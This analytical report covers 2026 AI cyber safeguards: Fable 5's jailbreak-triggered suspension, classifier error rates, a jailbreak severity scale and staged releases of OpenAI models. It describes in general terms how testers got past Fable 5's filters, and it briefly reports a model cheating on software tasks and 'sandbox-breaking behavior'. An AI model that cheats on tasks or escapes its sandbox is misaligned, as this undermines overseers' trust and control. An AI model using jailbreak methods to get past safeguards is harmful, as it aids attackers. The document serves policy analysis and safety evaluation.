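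In its system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic based the decision on the model's capabilities. With little human steering, the model found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, and in many cases it wrote working exploits. It solved all 35 problems that Anthropic used from Cybench, a set of hacking-competition challenges, in all ten attempts, so that test could no longer distinguish between strong models. It was also the first model to complete a simulated attack on a company network, which testers estimated would take an expert more than ten hours. However, the simulation lacked many of the defences of a real network, and the model failed a separate simulation of industrial equipment.

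No capability threshold required Anthropic to withhold the model. A footnote in the system card says that the decision "does not stem from" the requirements of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's main safety policy. Under that policy, Anthropic assessed the risk of catastrophe from chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated AI research, and judged each risk to be low. It did not assess the risk from cyberattacks under the policy.

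They do appear in a separate document, Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which has two tiers of cyber risk. A model in the lower tier gives useful technical help with known attack methods, but people must still do part of the work in large operations. A model in the upper tier runs whole operations by itself and develops new methods. In June Anthropic put Claude Mythos 5 in the lower tier. Mythos 5 is slightly stronger than Mythos Preview at most cyber tasks, so Mythos Preview presumably belonged there too.

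Readers of the forum LessWrong disagreed about what the footnote implied. In the discussion of *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier*, a commenter objected to the view that the policy had failed to stop a dangerous release, and suggested instead that Anthropic saw a specific danger of a kind the policy was not written for. The two readings are compatible, because Anthropic held the model back even though its policy would have let the company sell it to everyone.

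A voluntary restriction also has no written condition for lifting it. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for such dangers, came closest to giving one when he told Lyngaas that the company was not comfortable with a general release and had "a long way to go" on safeguards. By that reasoning, better safeguards could justify a release even if the next model was more capable. Anthropic's classifiers monitored the Glasswing partners without blocking anything, but the company planned to block the most harmful uses in any model it released generally.

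### One model in two forms

Two months later Anthropic released a more capable model to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 launched on 9 June with safeguards against hacking and sensitive biology, while Mythos 5, with some of the safeguards lifted, went to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5* quotes Anthropic's promise that everyone with access to Mythos Preview could upgrade to Mythos 5. Like the later 5.1 versions, the two products shared weights, and Fable 5 passed blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8.

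The cyber safeguards were therefore meant to reduce what the public could get from the level of Mythos 5 to that of Opus 4.8. With safeguards off, the models scored as follows:

| Test | Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full exploits in the Firefox test | 88.4% | 70.8% | 8.8% |
| ExploitBench, average flags out of 16 | 10.75 | 9.90 | 5.56 |
| OSS-Fuzz, finding a flaw without clues and gaining at least some control over memory | 32.4% | 31.1% | 18.2% |
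| CyberGym, reproducing a known flaw from a description | 83.8% | 83.1% | 78.1% |

The gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 depends heavily on the task. Opus 4.8 is nearly as good at reproducing a flaw that someone has already described, but Mythos 5 is ten times as likely to write a full Firefox exploit. That difference mattered when Anthropic argued that weaker models could match what Fable 5 had done.

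In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of staff working on the safeguards by moving people from other teams. It also gave Fable 5 a larger "safety margin" than any earlier model, setting the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. On ExploitBench, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs, but only after an average of 27 turns, so the model had often done some work before the block. According to Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026), early data showed that at least 95% of sessions stayed on Fable 5 throughout. That figure covers all users, most of whom never ask about hacking.

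Anthropic tested the safeguards in several ways before release. An automated attacker got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short hacking tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7 under their default safeguards. A public competition offered rewards for breaking similar safeguards on Opus 4.8. Of about 100,000 attempts, two produced a jailbreak, each for a single, simpler task.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, had more success. Within a few hours, its testers found a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to complete several steps of a malicious task, but they could not reliably get it to complete a long task in full. Anthropic released Fable 5 knowing that narrow jailbreaks existed. It published AISI's result on launch day and said it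 expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts.

### The order of 12 June

Amazon researchers then found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of their report, and at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June Anthropic received an export-control directive. It barred every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

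The public learned little about the government's reasons. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter cited national security authorities but gave no details of the concern, and that the government had provided only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. *AISN #76*, a newsletter from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, attributes the order to national security concerns about the models' cyber abilities.

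There is a reasonable case for a short suspension. The report showed a filter failing on a model that, without its filters, could write a Firefox exploit in 88% of attempts. If the same technique had unlocked that ability, each day without a suspension would have given attackers access to a tool they could not get elsewhere. Even a small chance of this could justify a pause of a few days to check.

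The order was badly matched to that risk. A jailbreak works as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one, but the order applied only to foreigners. It also covered Mythos 5, whose vetted users already had access to the abilities that Fable 5's filters blocked, so a bypass of those filters revealed nothing new about what these users could do. According to Anthropic's statement, the order did not affect its other models, which would include Mythos Preview, a model with similar abilities and no blocking filters.

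In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in the use of export controls and told AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed ways to determine a user's nationality.

Anthropic objected to the standard as well as the facts. It argued that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, so recalling models for such a finding would "essentially halt all new model deployments". This would follow if the rule applied to any model with a narrow jailbreak, but a government could apply it only to models whose hidden abilities go far beyond those already available. Most new models would pass that test, although Fable 5 would not. Anthropic's complaint about procedure was more persuasive. It accepts that a government should be able to block an unsafe release, but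 wants this done through a transparent statutory process. The June letter included neither a technical finding the company could answer nor a way to get the order lifted.

### The evidence for lifting the order

The restrictions ended in stages. On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5, the version without the cyber filters, to a set of US organisations. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 was available worldwide the next day, 19 days after the suspension. Anthropic was still working with the government to restore access for the other Glasswing partners, including those abroad. Mythos 5 came back first, to customers the government had approved, which fits the distinction between trusted access and blocked subjects, since trust in a known user does not depend on how well a filter works.

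Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. In the rest, the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. "Over 99%" is imprecise, because a filter that blocks 99.1% of attempts lets through nine times as many as one that blocks 99.9%. The difference may not matter much, though, for a known technique when the responses that get through are harmless.

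A high block rate for a known technique is very weak evidence of how well the classifier blocks unknown ones. Anthropic trained the classifier to recognise this bypass, so the 99% block rate shows that the training worked. An attacker will choose the best technique still open. Blocking Amazon's method makes an attack harder only if that method was the best available, and then only by the difference between it and the next best. Anthropic does not report whether the new classifier also stops the jailbreak that the UK testers had found before launch.

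A better test would borrow the design of Deeb and Roger's unlearning experiment. Anthropic could train a classifier on several families of bypass and measure how often it blocks bypasses from families left out of training. This would directly estimate how well the classifier handles methods its designers have not seen.

Anthropic estimated that the 100,000 attempts in the public competition took about 1,000 hours of work. Two successes in that time suggest roughly one single-task jailbreak every 500 hours. If discoveries occur at random at a constant rate, the 95% interval runs from one every 140 hours to one every 4,100. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, but by the $3/n$ rule, the true rate of universal jailbreaks could still be as high as one in about 330 hours, which is less than a week's work for ten people.

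These estimates are probably too favourable to Anthropic. The competitors could not automate their attacks through the API or go back to an earlier point in a conversation after a block, and the UK testers, using different methods, succeeded much sooner. However, besides using the classifiers, Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks and shut down successful attacks. A real attacker might therefore lose an account long before 330 hours had passed.

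The second piece of evidence came from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's testing body. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is more useful than the block rate, because CAISI had no product to sell and also tested the old safeguards. But Anthropic gives no numbers from the tests, such as hours spent or tasks completed. And if the old safeguards were already extraordinarily strong, the new classifier can't have been what made Fable 5 safe to release. CAISI's verdict supports lifting the order mainly by suggesting that the original safeguards were good enough.

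Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, computing power for joint research, and prompt notice of serious jailbreaks. It agreed to take part in a clearinghouse for software flaws set up under an executive order of 2 June. According to the Center for AI Safety, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly adds that Anthropic will collaborate with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. These promises may help with the next model, but they do not change what a user could get out of Fable 5 on 1 July, so they look more like terms of a settlement than evidence about residual risk.

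The settlement gives Fable 5 no lasting protection. The government still has the export-control powers it used in June, and neither side has published a test result that would prevent a second order or trigger one.

Security professionals bear much of the burden of the stricter filters. In a July post on its cyber safeguards, Anthropic says it intends to block work including penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission), bug bounties and exploit development, though it accepts that these are a routine part of the profession. Legitimate testers differ from criminals in who they are and what they have permission to do, which a classifier usually cannot establish from a request. Anthropic says it will block such work until it can better limit access to people it knows to be legitimate.

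Even before the order, many users had complained that the filters were too broad. The new classifier flagged even more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, though Anthropic later relaxed some of the filters.

### Whether availability elsewhere defeats a restriction

Anthropic's main argument against the order was that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. When the company tried the same tasks on weaker models, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could all find the flaws described in Amazon's report. Eight models, including the small and much older Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the one exploit demonstration. In its first statement, Anthropic also said that the flaws it had seen were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass.

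If this is right, withdrawing Fable 5 did not stop anyone from doing what the report described. In *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*, Techzine agrees that the jailbreak was minor at most and the government's response disproportionate, though it admits it knows very little about the specifics.

The argument works only if the comparison covers everything the bypass makes possible. Let $T$ be the set of tasks that a bypass opens up, $F(t)$ the help an attacker gets from the bypassed model on task $t$, and $B(t)$ the best help available elsewhere. The bypass adds

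$$G = \max_{t \in T}\,[F(t) - B(t)]$$

Anthropic showed that the difference is about zero for the tasks in Amazon's report. Those tasks may have been so easy that a strong and a weak model do equally well on them. The danger would come from tasks like the Firefox test, where Mythos 5 succeeds ten times as often as Opus 4.8. To show that $G$ is small, someone has to apply the technique to hard tasks and see whether the filters still work.

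Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos-class models and allowed only one kind of borderline behaviour. This may well be true, since the company worked on the report with Amazon and the government for two weeks. But *Redeploying Fable 5* contains no results for the technique on harder targets, so outsiders have to take this claim on trust.

Anthropic's description of the episode as "routine defensive" work also fits poorly with its July statement that it blocks the automatic generation of exploits, because Fable 5 had written code demonstrating one. The exploit was apparently so easy that the code helped nobody, but the bypass had got the model to perform a type of task that Anthropic intends to block. With a different flaw, the result might have been more serious.

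It also matters who can obtain the alternative models and whether they can be withdrawn. Kimi K2.7 is the strongest example on Anthropic's list because its weights are public and no government order can recall them. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 run on their developers' servers, where the companies can watch for abuse and close accounts, and a government could restrict those models too. If each company defends its model by saying that rivals offer the same thing, every restriction looks pointless on its own, although restricting all the models together might work.

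Five of the eight models that reproduced the exploit were Anthropic's own. If a developer may count its own earlier releases as "available elsewhere," each release can lower the standard for the next. The gpt-oss case raised a similar worry about many small steps adding up to a large one. An outside reviewer could address this by setting a fixed limit on how much a model may help attackers, in addition to comparing it with existing tools.

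A restriction is therefore not justified when attackers can readily get an equally good substitute for everything it blocks and no realistic action would remove that substitute. Kimi K2.7 seems to meet that test for the flaws and the exploit in Amazon's report. However, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 are far behind Mythos 5 at writing harder exploits, so the availability of substitutes supports ending the recall but gives no reason to stop filtering requests for harder exploits.

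The argument also counts against the new classifier. If any attacker could get the same results from an open-weight model, blocking them on Fable 5 prevents very little harm, while the false positives inconvenience people who are fixing their own code. On Anthropic's own account, the classifier may have added little to public safety, even though it did more than any other measure to settle the dispute.

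### A severity score for jailbreaks

Part of the problem in June was that Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak was. When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back, it proposed a scale it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The July draft, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

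An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds the results:

| Axis | What raises the score | What gives zero |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability gain | The output speeds up even expert attackers | Existing tools can already do as much |
| Breadth | One technique works on many targets or kinds of attack | It works on a single flaw |
| Ease of weaponisation | Someone with little skill at using AI models can turn it into an attack | (The draft stresses skilled prompting and many retries as signs of a low score) |
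| Discoverability | The technique is public or easy to find | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted person is keeping it secret |

If the capability gain is zero, the assessor rates the jailbreak CJS-0, whatever its other features. Otherwise the sum sets a minimum level. The assessor may not lower this level but may raise it, for example if the model has revealed a new and critical flaw in widely used software.

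Anthropic's main worked example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software. In this hypothetical, someone jailbreaks a model just before the flaw became public in December 2021 and gets the model to find it. Anthropic assumes that no other tool could have found the flaw, so the capability gain would have been large. If the jailbreak worked only on that flaw, its breadth score would be zero, but the assessor could still raise the final level because so many systems were exposed.

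If someone got the same answer from a model today, the capability gain would be zero and the jailbreak would be rated CJS-0, because every security scanner detects Log4Shell. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives two other examples. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many kinds of attack is rated CJS-4, while a harmless database attack of the sort found in common tutorials is rated CJS-0.

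By this method, the bypass in the Amazon report would score CJS-0 if Anthropic's comparison with other models is complete. The first axis relies on the argument from availability elsewhere, so it has the same weakness. An assessor who looks only at the outputs in a report may give a zero to a technique that would do far more on a harder target.

The Frontier Model Forum has since taken over the project. Kumari's *Explained* describes the Forum's framework as a common method for OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other members. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* reports that this is version 1.0, open for comment until 21 December, and that the Forum advises against relying on it before then. The framework keeps the four axes but scores each from zero to three. It groups them into severity (capability gain and scope) and likelihood (ease of deployment and discovery).

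The top score for capability gain now means that the jailbroken model performs about as well as one without safeguards. A technique scores three for scope if it works across at least two unrelated kinds of attack without being redesigned. The Forum also made capability gain both a floor and a ceiling for the rest of the score. The ceiling prevents a technique that adds little capability from scoring highly just because it is public and easy to use, which simple addition would allow.

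Agreeing on a scale does not settle who should apply it. Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, which produced the study of pre- and post-mitigation scores, is also an author of *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*. The article reports that developers listen to outside testers but dispute how severe the findings are, decide for themselves when to update safeguards, and do not guarantee any action. A developer that scores jailbreaks of its own models has an interest in finding no capability gain. The government could err the other way by acting on a report before anyone has measured the gain. The score would be more credible if a body such as CAISI assigned it and published its reasons.

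Even a well-judged score describes only one jailbreak. A model with twenty known CJS-1 jailbreaks may be riskier than one with a single CJS-2 jailbreak, especially if attackers can combine the twenty. The July draft leaves that judgment to the assessor. It also doesn't specify which score should lead a government to suspend a model. Anthropic does commit to starting work immediately on a fix for any jailbreak in the most severe class, such as one that attackers are already using to do devastating damage to power grids or banks.

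### The staged release of GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI went through a milder version of the same process. On 26 June, the day the government approved the return of Mythos 5, OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models but gave them only to a small group of trusted partners. The government had asked OpenAI to delay the public release so that it could evaluate the models first, reportedly because of cyber concerns like those about Fable 5. Access stayed limited until 9 July.

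The models' underlying capabilities were enough reason for the government to make this request, before any jailbreak report had shown that the safeguards could fail. The Center for AI Safety notes that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the three, had improved at carrying out biology and cyber tasks on its own, and that OpenAI described the model's safeguards as the company's most robust so far.

Delaying a release disrupts users much less than recalling a model. Nobody had yet built a product on GPT-5.6 or come to depend on it, whereas Anthropic had to cut off Fable 5's customers without notice. The trusted partners could also use the new models during the delay, and the government did not use nationality to decide who had access. A delay can therefore be justified by weaker evidence of danger than a recall.

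The request still went further than the stated concern. It held back the whole series, although OpenAI said that the two smaller models, Terra and Luna, did not advance the frontier. If similar models were already on the market, that was a stronger argument against restricting these two than against restricting Sol. Limiting access to a short list of partners also could not address every risk from Sol. METR caught it cheating on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same way, and a model can cheat as easily when working for a trusted user as for a stranger.

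OpenAI complied but called the preview a "short-term step" and said government control of access should not become the long-term default. Like Anthropic, it wanted a repeatable process for later releases. The Center for AI Safety's account includes no score or finding that would end the preview, so other developers could not learn from it what evidence would get their own models released.

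## How Anthropic relaxed Fable 5's safeguards

When Claude Fable 5 returned on 1 July, its cyber filters flagged more harmless requests than they had at launch. Anthropic then loosened the model's safeguards in three steps: a new biology classifier on 7 August, Fable 5.1 on 1 September and Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Each time, the public learned how much less often the filters flagged requests. The evidence that the filters still caught dangerous requests ranged from one vague sentence in August to several outside tests in September.

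### How the safety margin works

A classifier has to separate harmless requests from harmful ones, and many requests are hard to place. Anthropic deliberately sets the blocking threshold well on the harmless side, so the classifier also blocks some requests that are probably harmless. These requests make up the safety margin. If the classifier rates a harmful request as somewhat safer than it is, the request may still fall within the margin and be blocked. The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because a trick that makes requests look slightly more innocent may only unblock requests that were never very dangerous.

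In its July post on cyber safeguards, Anthropic divided requests into four classes:

| Class | Examples | Intended treatment by Fable 5's filters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to people it knows to be legitimate |
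| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing logs | Allow, apart from errors caused by the margin |

Blocks can therefore become rarer for three reasons, and a count of blocks does not show which of them happened. Anthropic may have made the classifier better at telling the classes apart. It may have raised the threshold for blocking and accepted that more harmful requests will get through. Or it may have decided to allow a kind of request it used to block.

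### What users lost in June 2026

Few sessions set off the filters at launch, but people asking about biology were affected far more than others, because Anthropic had chosen to block almost all biology. The Italian technology site Il Software reports that the immunologist Derya Unutmaz set off the filters with standard cancer terminology. People asking about symptoms or lab results could also get answers from a weaker model.

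How much a user loses from a false positive depends on the task. Claude Opus 4.8, which answered the blocked requests, can explain a blood test well. But Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Fable 5's lead over the company's other models grows with the length and complexity of the task. A researcher in the middle of a long analysis would therefore lose much more.

Anthropic defended the wide margin by comparing it with holding back the whole model for weeks or months while it refined the filters. The early release was clearly better for programmers who never ask about biology, but biologists gained little from it. The comparison also does not show that the margin had to be so wide.

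Under one of the June restrictions, when Anthropic's systems detected work on frontier AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models, they would weaken Fable 5's answers without telling the user. A paragraph in the 319-page system card disclosed this, according to Goldman (2026) in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. The system card, quoted by thezvi in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, lists methods such as modifying the prompt and using steering vectors, which alter a model's internal activity as it runs. Anthropic expected the restriction to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

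Researchers objected within hours. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, called the policy "secret sabotage", and Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "anti-science". Anthropic apologised and made the restriction visible but did not remove it, so these requests now fall back openly to Opus 4.8. It warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. The developer Simon Willison thought Anthropic should have dropped the restriction entirely (Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*).

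Hiding a safeguard can make it harder to evade, because an attacker who sees a block knows to try something else. But users cannot report a false positive they don't notice, and outside testers who measured Fable 5's skill at AI development would have recorded a low score without knowing that a safeguard had caused it. Il Software similarly argues that hidden limits prevent an objective assessment of what the model can do.

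Overblocking also hurt Anthropic's business. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between AI models, as saying that his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interventions. Security also suffers if defenders can't use the best tools. In Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026), Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks argued that a capability limited to 200 organisations "barely moves the needle", and that defenders can only match attackers' speed when everyone can check their own code.

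### Why a false-positive figure is not enough

Suppose users send 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. If the classifier blocks 10% of the harmless requests and misses 1% of the harmful ones, it produces 99,900 false positives and 10 misses.

Now suppose the developer cuts false positives by 85%, to 14,985. If it does this by improving the classifier, there may still be only 10 misses, but if the miss rate rises to 3%, there will be 30.

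The result could be worse if the developer only moved the line. Suppose the classifier gives each request a danger score $s$ and blocks the request when $s$ is above a limit $t$. The two error rates are

$$P(s > t \mid \text{harmless}) \quad \text{and} \quad P(s \le t \mid \text{harmful})$$

Raising the threshold $t$ blocks fewer harmless requests but misses more harmful ones. If the scores of harmless and harmful requests follow two bell curves of equal width, blocking 10% of harmless requests and missing 1% of harmful ones means that the curves' centres are about 3.6 standard deviations apart. Raising $t$ until only 1.5% of harmless requests are blocked then increases the share of harmful requests missed to about 7.5%.

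| Case | False positives | Misses | Total blocks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original classifier | 99,900 | 10 | 100,890 |
| Better classifier, same miss rate | 14,985 | 10 | 15,975 |
| Miss rate rises to 3% | 14,985 | 30 | 15,955 |
| Same classifier, higher limit | 14,985 | 75 | 15,910 |

Total blocks fall by 84% in all three of the later cases. Harmful requests are so rare that catching or missing them barely affects the total. If the new classifier missed all 1,000 harmful requests, total blocks would fall by 85% instead. A developer could also eliminate false positives by switching the classifier off.

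In the 3% case, the looser filter lets through about 4,250 more harmless requests for each additional harmful one. That may be worth accepting if the typical miss is a minor piece of hacking advice, but not if it is a step towards a pandemic weapon. A higher miss rate also helps an attacker who keeps rewording a blocked request. If the attempts are independent, the attacker would need 100 on average at a 1% miss rate but only 33 at 3%, which would give the developer fewer chances to notice.

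Anyone deciding whether to loosen a filter needs its miss rate before and after the change, measured on the same harmful requests. The test also has to be large enough, because by the $3/n$ rule, a classifier that catches all of 100 harmful examples could still miss 3% of such requests.

### The biology update of 7 August

Anthropic relaxed Fable 5's biology safeguards first. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the rules that distinguish allowed from blocked content, to describe harmless uses in more detail. The company then produced new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%.

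That figure counts all biology fallbacks, including those for requests that Anthropic still wants to divert. Users could now get Fable 5's help with lab results, symptoms and biology lessons, and clinicians could get more support with their work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, so Fable 5 remained unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

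Better rules can't easily solve the problem for professionals, because dangerous and useful work often look the same. Scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril after isolating the parts of a snake's venom that sharply lower blood pressure, and vaccine makers have to grow a live pathogen to produce a live vaccine. Anthropic also worries that sophisticated attackers know how to disguise a weapons project as ordinary research.

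Anthropic published very little evidence on how often the classifier misses content it should block. The company says it verified that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content, but gives no miss rate for either the old or the new version. Experts inside and outside the company commented on the changes. Their comments are useful for deciding what to block, but do not measure how often the classifier blocks it. Anthropic's post mentions no outside test.

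The update was probably still reasonable for the simplest questions. A filter that blocks almost all biology must block much that no weapon-maker needs, and letting people ask about their cholesterol adds almost nothing to the risk. But this reasoning holds only if the new filter allows and blocks what Anthropic says it does. In the same post, Anthropic says that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant uplift in biology, so the protection came from the safeguards, not from a lack of ability.

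By August, Anthropic had also switched the model that answers blocked biology requests from Opus 4.8, used at launch, to the newer Claude Opus 5. Anthropic says Opus 5 is less capable than Fable 5 in biology and cannot help a malicious user as much. But Opus 5 is better than Opus 4.8, so a blocked user gets more help than before, and counting fallbacks does not capture this. The protection now depends partly on Opus 5's own biology safeguards.

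### Fable 5.1 and the search for software flaws

The September release mainly relaxed the cyber filters. Axios reports roughly 60% fewer cyber interventions per session for some users. Finance.ua's *Anthropic представила Claude Fable 5.1 і Mythos 5.1* identifies them as users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and gives Fable 5 as the baseline for the comparison.

Both also give a figure of 85% for biology, but this appears to be the same reduction as in August. Anthropic's system card says Fable 5.1 has the same biology safeguards as Fable 5, and Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5.1 & Mythos 5.1* measures the figure against Fable 5's original safeguards. Free Press Journal describes the 85% as a fall in false positives on harmless medical questions, a narrower measure than the August post's count of all biology fallbacks.

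Part of the cyber reduction came from Anthropic's decision to let anyone use Fable 5.1 to find vulnerabilities in source code, the readable form in which programmers write software. The filters still blocked writing exploits, penetration testing and searching for flaws in binaries, the compiled form in which companies often distribute programs. Anthropic reasons that defenders usually have the source code for their own systems, while attackers often have only the binary.

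The distinction is weaker for open-source software, since attackers can read that code too, but the model's scores without safeguards give some support to the new rule. In Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test, which covers about 830 entry points in 228 open-source projects, the underlying model found a flaw in 78.7% of trials. Opus 5, which was already allowed to look for flaws in source code, found one in 79.4%. However, the underlying model took control of the program's execution, the top score, on 17 targets, compared with four for Opus 5. Letting the public find flaws with Fable 5.1 therefore added little to what Opus 5 offered, but letting them develop exploits would have added much more.

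Anthropic says it also gave Fable 5.1 a wider safety margin because the model was more capable. A classifier can have a wider margin and still produce fewer false positives if it has improved or if more requests are now on the permitted list. To measure the change, Anthropic sampled cyber-related traffic from two older models and had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1's filters blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5's did, but more than Opus 5's.

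This time Anthropic published several kinds of evidence about harmful requests that its classifiers miss. In a test of known harmful cyber requests, Fable 5.1's classifiers reached the top of the scale. That is reassuring, but the test can't show whether the next version is better, because the score can't go any higher. Anthropic also ran its adaptive attacker eight times against each of four models, on tasks such as ransomware and data theft. Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5.

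Outside groups also tested the safeguards. Work by Trajectory Labs and 10a Labs produced no complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. Gray Swan ran its automated attacker on 24 code files with known vulnerabilities. The attacker got the model to identify the flaws and sometimes to write inputs that demonstrated them, but never to write a working exploit.

Anthropic did not count those demonstrations as failures, because its policy now permits them. The Amazon report that led to the June export controls had described similar output from Fable 5. When a developer permits more, output that once counted as a jailbreak can count as normal use, so the safeguards seem to perform better without catching anything more. Tests of whether an attacker obtained a complete exploit avoid this problem, so they are the strongest evidence for the September change.

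Anthropic also weakened its data retention safeguard for some customers. It had been keeping Fable 5 users' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) lists data retention among the customer concerns that the release addressed. Finance.ua reports that Anthropic would let business customers store the data on their own infrastructure starting in autumn, and would let eligible ones use Fable 5.1 without data retention until then. These customers are easier to identify than anonymous users, but someone who took over an employee's account would leave less evidence. The figures for blocked requests do not reflect this change.

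Anthropic turned to trusted access for professional biologists. Its Life Sciences Verification Program, which Free Press Journal says it developed with the US government, gives vetted users access to Claude models with looser biology safeguards. The August classifier could not tell a vaccine researcher from an attacker if both sent the same request, but only the researcher should pass the vetting. At first, Mythos 5.1 was available only to selected organisations in the United States, so many legitimate researchers still had to wait.

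### Fable 5.2 and the remaining blocks

Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early testing. Cyber blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. But BusinessToday's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* says the 55% drop was in "unnecessary" blocks. If Help Net Security is right, the figure includes blocks of harmful requests, so it cannot show that the filter became more accurate.

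If the biology figures are comparable, a 40% cut after an 85% cut leaves about 9% of the fallbacks that users saw at launch. Fable 5.2 still diverts most biology research to Opus 5, and penetration testing and exploit writing to Opus 4.8. Organisations that need more access can apply for Mythos 5.2 through the verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences, both of which Anthropic had recently expanded, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Business customers can also use Mythos 5.2 without this vetting through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws.

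Anthropic says that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's. That is the right claim to make, but it needs test results to support it. The UK AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design tested the underlying model before release. Such tests can show how much damage a failed filter might allow, but not how often the filter fails.

The model behind the filters had also improved, which weakens the September case for letting everyone search source code. In July, Anthropic had said it wanted to block Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models could not find. Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 without safeguards, a difference of about 150 flaws. A security firm told Anthropic that every other frontier model it tried had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found.

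thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes Fable 5.2's cyber safeguards as similar to those of Opus 5.5. If they still allow anyone to search source code for flaws, the public may now be able to find some of the vulnerabilities that the July rule was meant to keep out of reach. Anthropic could check this by giving Fable 5.2, with its filters on, source code containing flaws that Opus 5.5 fails to find.

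## GPT-6 Astra and its withheld cyber capabilities

On 1 September 2026, the day Anthropic released Fable 5.1, OpenAI gave its new model, GPT-6 Astra, a cybersecurity rating of Critical, the highest level in the company's policy. No earlier OpenAI model had reached that level. OpenAI began releasing Astra two days later with safeguards that block advanced cyber requests, and limited the full capability to a small group of testers.

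OpenAI based Astra's Critical rating on what the model could do with its safeguards loosened, and based the release decision on how hard those safeguards were to get past. How well the safeguards performed did not affect the rating.

### The results behind the Critical rating

On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. A model earns that rating if it can either exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI's account of Astra matches the first criterion.

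The best evidence came from two experiments on widely used software. OpenAI gave Astra the source code, standard debugging tools, web access and up to 64 helper agents. Security experts monitored the experiments for safety and checked the results but were not allowed to suggest ideas or steer the work.

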